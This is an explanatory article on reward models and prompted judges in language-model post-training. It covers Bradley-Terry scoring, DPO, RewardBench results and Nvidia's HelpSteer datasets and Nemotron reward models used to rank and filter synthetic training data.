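# Large open-weight reward models as judges and data filters

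## What reward models and prompted judges do in an alignment pipeline

A reward model is a language model trained to score how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use these scores because no simple program can check many of the qualities they care about, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal was warranted. The scores stand in for human judgement during post-training, the stage in which a model that has learned to continue text learns to answer questions and follow instructions. A general language model can also score responses if instructed to, without any training for the task. It is then called a prompted judge, and the literature often calls the practice LLM-as-a-judge. Since 2024, developers have released several large reward models with open weights, which anyone may download and run under the terms of a licence.

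A reward model might be given the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc?" and two responses to score. Response A gives roughly 85 °C and explains that the air pressure is lower at the summit. Response B gives 100 °C, on the grounds that water always boils at that temperature. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, a developer filtering synthetic fine-tuning examples has a reason to discard B. A developer collecting preference pairs (a prompt with one response marked chosen and another marked rejected) can use the scores to mark A as chosen and B as rejected. If both responses came from a model undergoing reinforcement learning, the scores can serve directly as its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like A more likely.

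### Where the scores enter training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate example answers to prompts. The model learns from bad examples as well as good ones, so a judge filters the data before training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best go into the training set.

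Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows supervised fine-tuning with two more stages, training a reward model and optimising the language model against it. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the standard recipe. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on labellers' demonstrations, then trained a reward model on comparisons between two outputs for the same input. The fine-tuned model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the fine-tuned model to raise those scores. In such set-ups, PPO maximises the score minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from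 collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It takes a fixed set of preference pairs and raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that the model generates no new answers during training, which saves a good deal of computation. DPO also moves the judge earlier in the process. The judge labels the pairs once, before training, and the DPO step itself does not correct wrong labels.

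In best-of-N, the model writes N responses, the judge scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. Malik and colleagues class it as a way of using more computation at inference time, though researchers also use it as a baseline for RLHF.

### How comparisons become scores

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one, so most reward models learn from comparisons. To get from comparisons to a score for a single response, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B, given prompt x, to be

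P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the Mont Blanc example the difference is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The scores thus imply a 73% chance that an annotator would prefer A. Equal scores imply 50%, and a gap of 3 implies about 95%.

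For training, developers usually start from a language model that has already gone through SFT and add a linear layer that outputs one number. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected))

If annotators chose A, the loss here is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If they had chosen B, it would be about 1.31, and training would raise B's score relative to A's, eventually putting B ahead. OpenAI's team found that comparisons from the same labelling task were so correlated that when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit.

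Both formulas use only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 imply the same 73% and incur the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The added constant can therefore differ between prompts. If a second prompt asks for a limerick about a kettle, scores of −3.0 for a good limerick and −4.0 for a poor one fit the comparisons exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0 would.

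For most purposes this is harmless. Labelling a preference pair and picking the best of N both compare responses to a single prompt, so the constant drops out. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves the best attainable model under the penalised reinforcement learning objective unchanged. DPO actually depends on it. The derivation rewrites the score as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y, π_ref is the probability under the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty, plus a further term that is expensive to compute. But that further term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference, leaving

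DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

which needs no reward model at all.

The free constant causes trouble in filtering, because a rule such as "keep every example that scores above 1.5" compares responses to different prompts. It would keep the correct answer about Mont Blanc and discard the good limerick, even though nothing in the comparisons justifies treating them differently. In practice one network scores every prompt, so the offsets probably don't vary wildly between prompts, and a fixed threshold may work tolerably well. The loss does not guarantee this, so the developer has to test it.

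Centring a reward model's scores around zero does not make zero a reliable threshold for quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that penalises the square of the sum of each pair's two scores, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero. This is a sensible way to keep the members of an ensemble of reward models from drifting apart, but the better of two bad responses tends to score above zero, just as the better of two excellent ones does. Scores are a better guide to quality when the reward model has learned to predict human ratings of single responses, as some of Nvidia's have, because a 3 from such a model is meant to be the 3 that annotators would have given. A developer also cannot reuse a threshold from one reward model with another. Malik and colleagues warn that score ranges may differ widely and in ways that are not apparent,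 and they convert scores to ranks before comparing reward models on the same responses.

### Three kinds of judge

So far "reward model" has meant a scalar reward model, the kind with an added output layer. Two other kinds of judge write text.

| Judge | Reads | Outputs | Cost of one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and, as a rule, one response | A number | One pass through the model, with no text to generate |
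| Generative reward model | A prompt with one or more responses, in the template used in its training | A written assessment, then a score or verdict | The same pass, plus a step for every token of the assessment |
| Prompted judge | Instructions, a prompt and one or more responses | Whatever the instructions request: a digit, a verdict, reasons | Anything from one token to a long chain of reasoning, often on a much larger model |

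A generative reward model and a prompted judge can look identical from the outside, but only the reward model has been trained specifically to judge. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes scalar models as efficient and often strong on material that resembles their training data, but unable to explain why one response is better. It describes prompted judges as having broad world knowledge but falling for stylistic shortcuts because they apply no structured procedure. The paper promotes its own generative reward model, so it probably dwells on the weaknesses of the alternatives, but its description of what each kind outputs is uncontroversial. *IRPM* (2026) adds that a generative model can also improve its judgement by using more computation, which is not possible with a single fixed pass.

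Written reasoning can make a prompted judge much slower. Melikidze and colleagues tested Qwen 3 235B A22B, an open-weight general model, as a judge. It processed about 12,000 samples an hour when told to output only a digit, and about 800 when allowed to reason first. It was also less accurate with reasoning, scoring the preferred response higher in about 73.5% of pairs, compared with 76.7% without it. These results come from one model with one set of instructions. On legal questions, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *LegalRewardBench* that reasoning usually raised a prompted judge's accuracy, though it raised Claude Opus 4.7's by less than one percentage point and slightly lowered that of one small Qwen model.

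### Judging one response at a time, or two together

A pointwise judge scores each response separately, while a pairwise judge compares two responses and picks the better one. Developers train scalar reward models on pairs because the loss needs two scores, but they use the models pointwise, since the model scores each response without the other as input. Judges that generate text can work either way. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), for example, has baselines that include one prompted judge that rates a single response on a scale such as 1 to 10 and another that picks between two.

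Pointwise judging needs fewer model calls than pairwise judging once there are more than a few candidates. *RewardAnything* (2025) puts the number of calls for n responses at order n for pointwise scoring and order n² for comparing every pair. For 16 responses, that means 16 calls versus 120. Pointwise scores can also be used directly in reinforcement learning, whereas *IRPM* notes that relative verdicts must first be converted into calibrated scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise models when each candidate needs its own score and pairwise models when only relative quality matters.

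The case for pairwise judging is that judges that write their scores as text tend to give coarse ones. When Malik and colleagues asked general models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave the same rating to several responses to the same prompt. *RRC* (2026) reports a similar problem with a generative reward model trained to rate single responses. The probabilities behind its final label were so close to certainty that they hardly separated responses of similar quality. A partial remedy is to average the digits from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking the digit it writes. When Melikidze and colleagues tested this, ties fell from 14.7% of pairs to none.

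Pairwise judges can have position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of the order in which the two appear. A judge that sees one response at a time cannot have this bias. The usual precaution is to run the pairwise judge twice on each pair, once in each order. Huang and colleagues did this with their text-writing judges and averaged the two results, a step that their scalar models did not need. A judge that always picked the first response would be right in one order and wrong in the other, so it would score 50%, the same as chance. The precaution doubles the number of comparisons, so the 120 above become 240. It also cancels the bias only on average. When the two orders disagree on a pair, the developer still has no usable label for it.

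### What open weights allow, and what counts as large

A company that offers a judge through an online service can change or withdraw it, but a developer who has downloaded a judge's weights can rescore a dataset a year later with exactly the same judge, and other researchers can check the result. In *RewardBench*, the first large benchmark of reward models, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) kept the scores of private providers' models on the public leaderboard but left them out of the paper because they were "not reproducible".

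Judging can also require a large number of calls. To test their judge, Melikidze and colleagues scored two responses to each of some 60,800 prompts on four aspects of quality, which comes to about 486,000 calls for a single configuration. Running the judge on one's own hardware avoids per-call fees and sending the data elsewhere. Commercial providers' terms also commonly restrict customers from using outputs, including preference labels, to build competing models. An open-weight judge is not subject to those terms, although its own licence may set limits too. These advantages are not specific to reward models. The Qwen judge in that test was a general model with open weights, and a developer choosing between a reward model and a prompted judge may well have open-weight options for both.

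Reward models described as "large" vary in size by more than a factor of ten. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), several well-known reward models have 70 billion, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has 340 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model costs a small fraction of any of these to run. Whether the larger models judge better has to be measured.

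### Testing a judge against known answers

The standard test gives the judge pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and counts how often the judge picks that response. The difficulty is knowing which response is better. Before 2024, researchers mostly reused held-out data from earlier preference collections. Lambert and colleagues note that annotators disagreed so much in those collections that accuracy could not rise above 60 to 70%. For RewardBench, they assembled 2,985 prompts in which one response is worse for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a factual error.

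The prompts fall into four categories. Chat (358 prompts) pairs clearly good responses with clearly weaker ones, for example a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a 7-billion-parameter model. Chat Hard (456) includes closely matched responses and trick cases, such as fluent answers to a slightly different question from the one asked. Safety (740) tests whether the judge prefers refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless questions that contain alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and correct mathematics with incorrect mathematics. A scalar model scores the two responses separately and is correct if it gives the better one the higher score, so guessing would yield 50% accuracy.

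Scores below 50% are worse than chance and point to a systematic error. Starling-RM-34B got 91% of one set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons right, but only 31% of comparisons in which the rejected response had been written for a similar but different prompt. Its scores evidently depend more on the quality of the writing than on whether the response answers the question, so a developer who used it as a filter would let a lot of irrelevant text through.

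The ranking did not follow model size. The best open model in the 2024 paper was ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 89.0. Starling-RM-34B scored 81.4, and the best open-weight prompted judge, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 75.4. (These overall scores include a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. Later papers such as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) average only the other four categories, which would put ArmoRM at 90.8.) More recent evidence is less favorable to small reward models but does not rule them out. On the 1,331 Chinese legal pairs of Huang and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the better response 78.1% of the time, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-v3.2 at 77.8% and ahead of GPT-4o at 74.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 86.9%. A model of the same size from the same Skywork series, but built on Llama 3.1, scored only 70.9%, so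 the choice of base model mattered more here than the gap between 8 billion parameters and several hundred billion. A comparison that left out the 8B models would probably attribute gains to size that have other causes.

Top scores on RewardBench soon approached the maximum. One model in the original paper already scored 99.4% on Chat, and ArmoRM scored 97.3% on Reasoning. Walker (2024), in a glossary entry on RewardBench, lists Nemotron-4-340B-Reward first on the leaderboard with 92.2. When most of the leading scores fall within the last few points of the scale, a difference between two models may reflect a few ambiguous pairs or tuning to the test. The same leading models scored 20 or more points lower on the harder RewardBench 2 (2025).

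RewardBench had a more basic limitation from the start. It measures agreement with verified preferences, but a developer ultimately cares about how good the trained model is. Lambert and colleagues did not claim that benchmark scores predict this. They called correlating the benchmark with usefulness in RLHF a crucial next step, and had only begun experiments with best-of-N and PPO when they published.

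## Nvidia's Nemotron reward models: learning from ratings and from comparisons

The chipmaker Nvidia also publishes language models with open weights. Its reward models are useful for studying training methods because the company released the human judgements used to train them as well as the weights. In June 2024, Nvidia's researchers argued that a reward model should learn from ratings of single responses. By October, they had tested this approach against learning from comparisons of the same responses, and they revised their view because of the results.

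### HelpSteer2: about ten thousand rated pairs

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The team kept only the users' messages, since the licensing of ChatGPT's replies might have restricted commercial use. It also removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, which its annotators were not expected to judge. Nvidia's models, with 8 to 340 billion parameters, wrote 86% of the responses. The rest came from Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and from human writers.

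About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall rating, with a 4 for a response that fully matches the spirit of the request and a 0 for one that misses its point. Correctness covers both accuracy and completeness, and coherence covers clarity and self-consistency. The last two attributes describe style, and a higher rating on them is neither better nor worse. Complexity runs from words a child would understand to expert language, and verbosity from terse to long-winded.

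At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of the difference in points. For helpfulness, κ was 0.465 in the first round of collection. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.791 after it dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which people still differed by more than 2 points. For the other attributes, κ was 0.793 for correctness, but only 0.548 for verbosity and about 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. The final dataset excludes around half of all the annotations.

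The 0.791 probably overstates how well people agree about helpfulness, because keeping only the three closest ratings automatically raises κ. In the comparisons that the same project published later, κ rose from 0.489 on the raw annotations to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and discarded pairs with a wide spread. This filtering may still be good for training, but the resulting κ does not measure the chance that a new annotator would agree.

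### From a base model to five numbers

Nvidia built Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, released in June 2024, from Nemotron-4-340B-Base, a model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). At each token, the last of the base model's 96 layers produces a hidden state, a list of 18,432 numbers, which an output layer converts into probabilities for 256,000 possible next tokens. For the reward model, Nvidia replaced this output layer with a linear layer that has five outputs, one for each HelpSteer2 attribute (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so the new layer has only about 92,000 of the model's 340 billion weights.

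To judge a response, the reward model reads the conversation followed by the response. The five numbers come from the hidden state at the token that marks the end of the response, since only there has the model processed all of it. Training compares them with the annotators' ratings by squared error:

loss = average over the five attributes of (predicted rating − human rating)²

If annotators gave a response 3 for correctness and the model predicts 2, that attribute contributes a squared error of 1. If the model predicts 1, the squared error is 4. The model is therefore a regression reward model, which learns to reproduce ratings of single responses, and its loss never compares the two responses to a prompt.

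Training took two epochs, or passes, over about 20,300 responses in batches of 128. If each item in a batch is one response, the model received roughly 320 updates, which is a very short run. Nearly all of its ability to recognise a good answer must therefore have already been in the base model, and the ratings taught it to convert that ability into scores on the annotators' scale.

Many uses need a single score, for which Nvidia's model card recommends a weighted sum with the weights 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. The four zeros are for outputs that Nvidia did not train and included only to match the format of an older reward model. The other five weights appear to follow the order in which the card lists the attributes. The table applies the weights to three invented answers to the earlier question about the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc: a short correct answer, the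 same answer padded with unnecessary but not repetitive background, and a short answer that wrongly gives 100 °C.

| Attribute | Weight | Short, correct | Padded, correct | Short, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 6.14 | 5.48 | 2.28 |

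The short correct answer gets 1.20 + 2.96 + 1.84 + 0.47 − 0.33 = 6.14. Because verbosity has a negative weight, the padding lowers the score by 0.66 points, even though it leaves the helpfulness rating unchanged. This penalty is mild. If the extra text had raised both helpfulness and correctness by one point, it would have added 1.04 points, more than offsetting the penalty.

The weight on complexity is harder to defend. At 0.47 it is larger than the weight on helpfulness, so the model scores an answer in expert vocabulary above an equally helpful one in plain words. The annotators showed little sign of sharing that preference, since complexity had a correlation of only 0.18 with helpfulness in their ratings. The weights may reflect a benchmark. For a smaller reward model built on Llama 3 70B, Meta's open-weight model, Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good from bad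 responses in RewardBench, and gave complexity and verbosity no weight at all. If they chose the 340B weights in a similar way, there is no reason to expect them to suit every use. Helpfulness and correctness also had a correlation of 0.94, so the data can hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. Because the model reports the five ratings separately, a developer who cares about plain language could reasonably set the complexity weight to zero.

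The model accepts up to 4,096 tokens, prompt and response together, and is meant for English. The sample configuration on the model card spreads it over 16 GPUs.

### The RewardBench result in June 2024

At its release, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the highest overall score on RewardBench, 92.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as prompted judges, scored 88.1 and 84.7. Most of the lead came from the Chat Hard category, where Nemotron scored 87.1, Gemini 80.6 and GPT-4o 70.4. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Nemotron in the ordinary Chat category, 96.6 to 95.8. The nearest competitors were other reward models, ArmoRM at 90.8 and a proprietary model from Cohere at 89.5.

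The model's size helped, but the choice of data mattered far more. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3 70B on the same data, it scored 88.8, or 3.2 points less. When they trained Llama 3 70B on older datasets of human judgements, it scored 79.1 with Open Assistant, 73.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1 with the original HelpSteer, which had a single annotator for each response. The comparison between the two HelpSteer datasets is the most informative because both use the same five attributes and the same scale. The new dataset had better responses and at least three people rating each of them, and the reward model trained on it scored almost 23 points higher.

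### The argument about length

Nvidia's researchers also credited the training method. They claimed that one advantage of ratings over comparisons is that ratings avoid the arbitrary additive constant in Bradley-Terry scores.

The other claim, made by Wang and colleagues, is that a multi-attribute regression model can distinguish a wordy response from a good one because it learns verbosity as a separate quantity. Longer responses are more helpful on average, so a model that learns from comparisons can reduce its loss by giving longer responses higher scores, and it will then overrate long responses that are no better. Nvidia's technical report states as a finding that multi-attribute regression models are better at "disentangling real helpfulness from irrelevant artifacts" and that they capture finer differences between similar responses.

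This argument has a gap, because the squared-error loss does not stop the helpfulness output from relying on length. If annotators had tended to rate long responses as more helpful, the model would have learned to do the same, even with a second output for verbosity. The data probably protect against this better than the loss does. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer, so length is almost useless for predicting helpfulness. The negative weight on verbosity corrects further for length after training. If so, a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons with equally little length bias might do just as well.

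The June results could not settle this because the other training datasets differed from HelpSteer2 in their prompts, their responses and how careful their annotators were. Any of these differences could have produced the gap. A fair test needed ratings and comparisons of the same responses.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Nvidia already had the data for such a test because it had asked the HelpSteer2 annotators to compare the two responses after rating each one. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which appeared in October 2024 and then at ICLR 2025, released these comparisons and used them for what its abstract calls the first head-to-head test of the two methods on matched data.

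The annotators said which response was better and by how much: slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. They were instructed to consider instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped pairs with a wide spread and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

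These comparisons mostly agree with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. They also show differences that the ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

All the reward models in the experiment started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Two were regression models, one trained on all five attributes and one on helpfulness alone. The others used three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The table below gives the three losses, where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is the strength of the preference from 1 to 3. The last two columns show their values for a pair that annotators marked "much better" (m = 3).

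| Loss | Formula | Model puts the chosen response ahead by 1 | Model puts it behind by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 2.13 | 4.02 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) | 0.94 | 3.94 |

The plain loss doesn't account for preference strength, so a marginal preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. The margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, requires a gap in scores of about m or more, so even a correctly ranked pair incurs a substantial loss if its gap is too small. The scaled loss, which was new, multiplies the plain loss by m, which has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. It uses preference strength without requiring a particular gap, which seems sensible because the units of a Bradley-Terry score have no natural link to a scale from 1 to 3. It also gives less weight to slight preferences,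 where annotators are most likely to be wrong.

The researchers trained each Bradley-Terry version twice, once directly from the Llama model and once from the finished helpfulness regression model. The overall RewardBench scores were:

| Training method | Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | – |
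| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

In the first column, the best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model are 0.3 points apart. If we treat the test prompts as a random sample, each overall score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so this is a tie. The 1.2-point gap between the scaled and the plain loss is more suggestive, though still not large.

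Another reason for caution is that the researchers selected models using RewardBench itself. For each method, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the model from each run, and reported the one that scored highest. This inflates all the scores somewhat, and small differences between methods may come from luck in the selection. The five-attribute model had an extra advantage because the researchers also used RewardBench to choose its weights, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute. It still scored no higher than the model trained on helpfulness alone.

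### What became of the earlier argument

These results support a revised version of Nvidia's stronger argument for ratings, which was that they carry more information than a bare choice between two responses. Plain Bradley-Terry trailed regression by 1.5 points, but most of the gap disappeared once the loss took account of how strong each preference was. *HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that data format and training method matter less than whether the model uses all the information in the annotations.

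The results give less support to predicting several attributes. The helpfulness-only model scored 0.6 points higher on RewardBench than the multi-attribute model, which suggests that predicting verbosity separately was not important for recognising quality. However, RewardBench was not designed to isolate the effect of length, so the narrower claim that regression makes a reward model less prone to favour long responses remained untested. The multi-attribute model also still has the practical advantage that developers can see why a response scored as it did.

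A third method did clearly worse in the same experiment. The researchers trained models to write the annotators' justifications before naming the better response, and the best of these scored 88.1. A model trained to output only the name of the better response scored 90.0. This was a weak test of generative reward models because the dataset was small and its justifications were free-form. Later work trained such models in other ways.

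### The combination behind Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward

The highest score in the table, 93.7, came from training on both kinds of data. The model learned to predict helpfulness ratings for two epochs, then learned from the comparisons, with the scaled loss, for one. A second epoch of comparisons made it overfit, much as OpenAI's team had found. The gain depended on real comparisons. When the researchers instead made pairs from the ratings, marking the higher-rated response as chosen, the second stage left the score at 92.9, slightly below that of the regression model it had started from.

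The order of the two stages also mattered. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave a score of 92.2, lower than training on ratings alone. A likely reason is that a Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from about −35 to 5, so it started with very large errors when trained to predict ratings between 0 and 4.

Filtering the annotations also appears to have produced a better reward model, at least as RewardBench measures it. Putting back the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotations for each pair instead of the three closest lowered it to 92.3. The same filtering makes the published agreement figures hard to interpret.

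The last step used a technique called ExPO, which extends the change in a model's weights between two stages of training further in the same direction. The researchers tried more than two dozen factors and extended the change made by the comparison stage to 1.52 times its original size. This raised the score by 0.4 points to 94.1, though part of the gain may come from picking the best result among so many attempts. Nvidia released the model as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. On 1 October 2024 it ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench, 2.1 points above the 340B model, with about a fifth of its parameters.

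The runner-up was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, with 93.8. It led on Chat Hard by 91.4 to 85.7, and the researchers looked into why. Some parts of that category take their correct answers from human annotators and others from GPT-4. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts with human answers, but Skywork led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those with GPT-4's answers. Skywork's training data included judgements by GPT-4, so it may have learned to predict GPT-4's preferences in particular. Nvidia had an interest in this explanation, but the pattern fits it well. Nvidia's model had a smaller problem of its own, since 42 of its training prompts shared a run of seven words with RewardBench prompts. Retraining without them, and without ExPO, lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3.

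Unlike its predecessor's scores, the new model's scores have no fixed scale. On RewardBench's responses they ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be a chosen response as a rejected one. The researchers therefore recommend regression models for filtering fine-tuning data, where a developer may want an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning. Under this advice, the older 340B model remained the more natural choice for filtering, despite its lower benchmark score.

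### Using the scores to train a model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also offers some evidence that the better-scoring reward model trains better models. The main test was Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a win rate of 55.7% before further training. Reinforcement learning with PPO and the new reward model raised this to 58.6%. PPO with the older 70B regression model, which scored 88.8 on RewardBench, instead lowered it to 49.3%.

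Here the reward model with the higher benchmark score was also the more useful one. The two differed in base model, training data and loss, so the comparison does not show which of these was responsible. On another test, the average response had 1,729 characters before training, 1,506 after PPO with the regression model, and 1,843 after PPO with the new one. This could be because a reward model trained on comparisons favours long responses more, or because the longer responses were simply better, and the length figures do not show which.

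The training algorithm made a bigger difference than the reward model. With the same reward model, training with PPO gave a score of 58.6% on Arena Hard, while REINFORCE, a simpler method that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt, gave 85.0%. Responses grew to about 2,200 characters, but the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, also rose from 38.1 to 57.6, so padding is unlikely to explain the whole gain. However, all these tests used GPT-4 models as judges, and the researchers warn that such judges may be too weak to assess the strongest responses.

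DPO allows a more direct test of the two kinds of data because it needs no reward model. The model trained on real comparisons scored 52.8% on Arena Hard and 40.4 on AlpacaEval, while the one trained on pairs made from the ratings scored 47.7% and 32.6. Collecting comparisons directly worked better than deriving them from ratings, although both models scored lower on Arena Hard than the model before training.

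### HelpSteer3-Preference: more fields, more languages

Nvidia's next dataset contains comparisons but no attribute ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 compared pairs, up from 9,125 in the previous dataset, counting ties in both. The main change was in subject matter, as HelpSteer2 had excluded code and languages other than English. The new dataset has 8,857 pairs about code, in 14 programming languages, and 8,063 pairs in 13 natural languages, of which Chinese is the most common. Another 4,918 cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the remaining 18,638 are general.

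This required different annotators, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. They needed a relevant degree to judge scientific responses, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models. Seventeen models wrote the responses, and the conversations leading up to them were about 2,600 characters long, nearly four times as long as before.

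Wang and colleagues also stopped using RewardBench, because leading models had passed 95% and the test contained accidental clues. In its mathematics section, for example, correct and incorrect answers marked the final result in different formats, so a reward model could pick the right one without checking the mathematics. They switched to two harder tests: RM-Bench, where the better response may be the less polished one, and JudgeBench, which measures whether a judge can recognise correct answers to difficult questions.

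Nvidia trained its scalar reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which had performed best in the earlier experiment. The paper's main result is a gain of about 10 points over the best previously reported reward models on each test, with 82.4 on RM-Bench (up from 70.1) and 73.7 on JudgeBench (up from 64.3). These two scores come from different models, and part of the gain comes from the newer base model and the training method. The table includes a model trained the same way on the older data, which shows what the new data added.

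| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3, English subsets (general, science, code) | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual subset | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, all subsets | 78.5 | 68.9 |

With the base model and loss held fixed, the largest gain on each test is 5.1 points, about half the headline figure. More surprisingly, the model trained on the whole dataset beat the one trained on less than a quarter as much data by only 1.2 and 0.3 points. The preferences in the English and multilingual subsets evidently conflict somewhat, with the English ones favouring length more. Generative reward models trained on the same data handled the mixture better but needed much more compute per judgement.

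The model trained only on the code comparisons did no better on JudgeBench's coding questions than the model trained on the older dataset, which had excluded code. Both scored 54.8. The researchers suggest this is because the annotators also had to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark counts only whether the code is correct. The annotators' standard may well be better for a team that wants readable code.

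Finally, Wang and colleagues used three of the reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a version of REINFORCE. Its Arena Hard win rate rose from 62.4% to 87.0% with the English reward model, 80.7% with the older Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and 69.8% with the multilingual model. The multilingual model gave the smallest improvement even though it had the highest RM-Bench score of the three, 82.4, compared with 70.7 for the older model. The order was the same on the two other tests of the trained models. Each run took its prompts from its own reward model's training set, and the multilingual model's prompts were in languages other than English, which may explain part of its smaller improvement.

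## The Nemotron-4 340B pipeline: a reward model that filters and ranks synthetic data

The reinforcement learning experiments above used reward models to score responses during training, but Nvidia first used its 340B reward model to select training data for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, the chat model it released at the same time. People annotated only about 20,000 of the chat model's training examples. Half of these went into supervised fine-tuning, and the other half, HelpSteer2, was used both to train the reward model and as preference data. Nvidia says over 98% of the data for supervised and preference fine-tuning was synthetic.

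The reward model made it possible to filter a large amount of synthetic data using few human judgements. It was trained on HelpSteer2 and then scored hundreds of thousands of responses that no annotator had read. Its faults carry over to the data it selects, so if it overrates answers that use expert vocabulary, for instance, every dataset it filters will have that bias.

Nvidia also offered the pipeline to other developers. In *NVIDIA Releases Open Synthetic Data Generation Pipeline for Training Large Language Models*, Patel describes the instruct model as the generator and the reward model as the filter, and says their licence permits commercial use.

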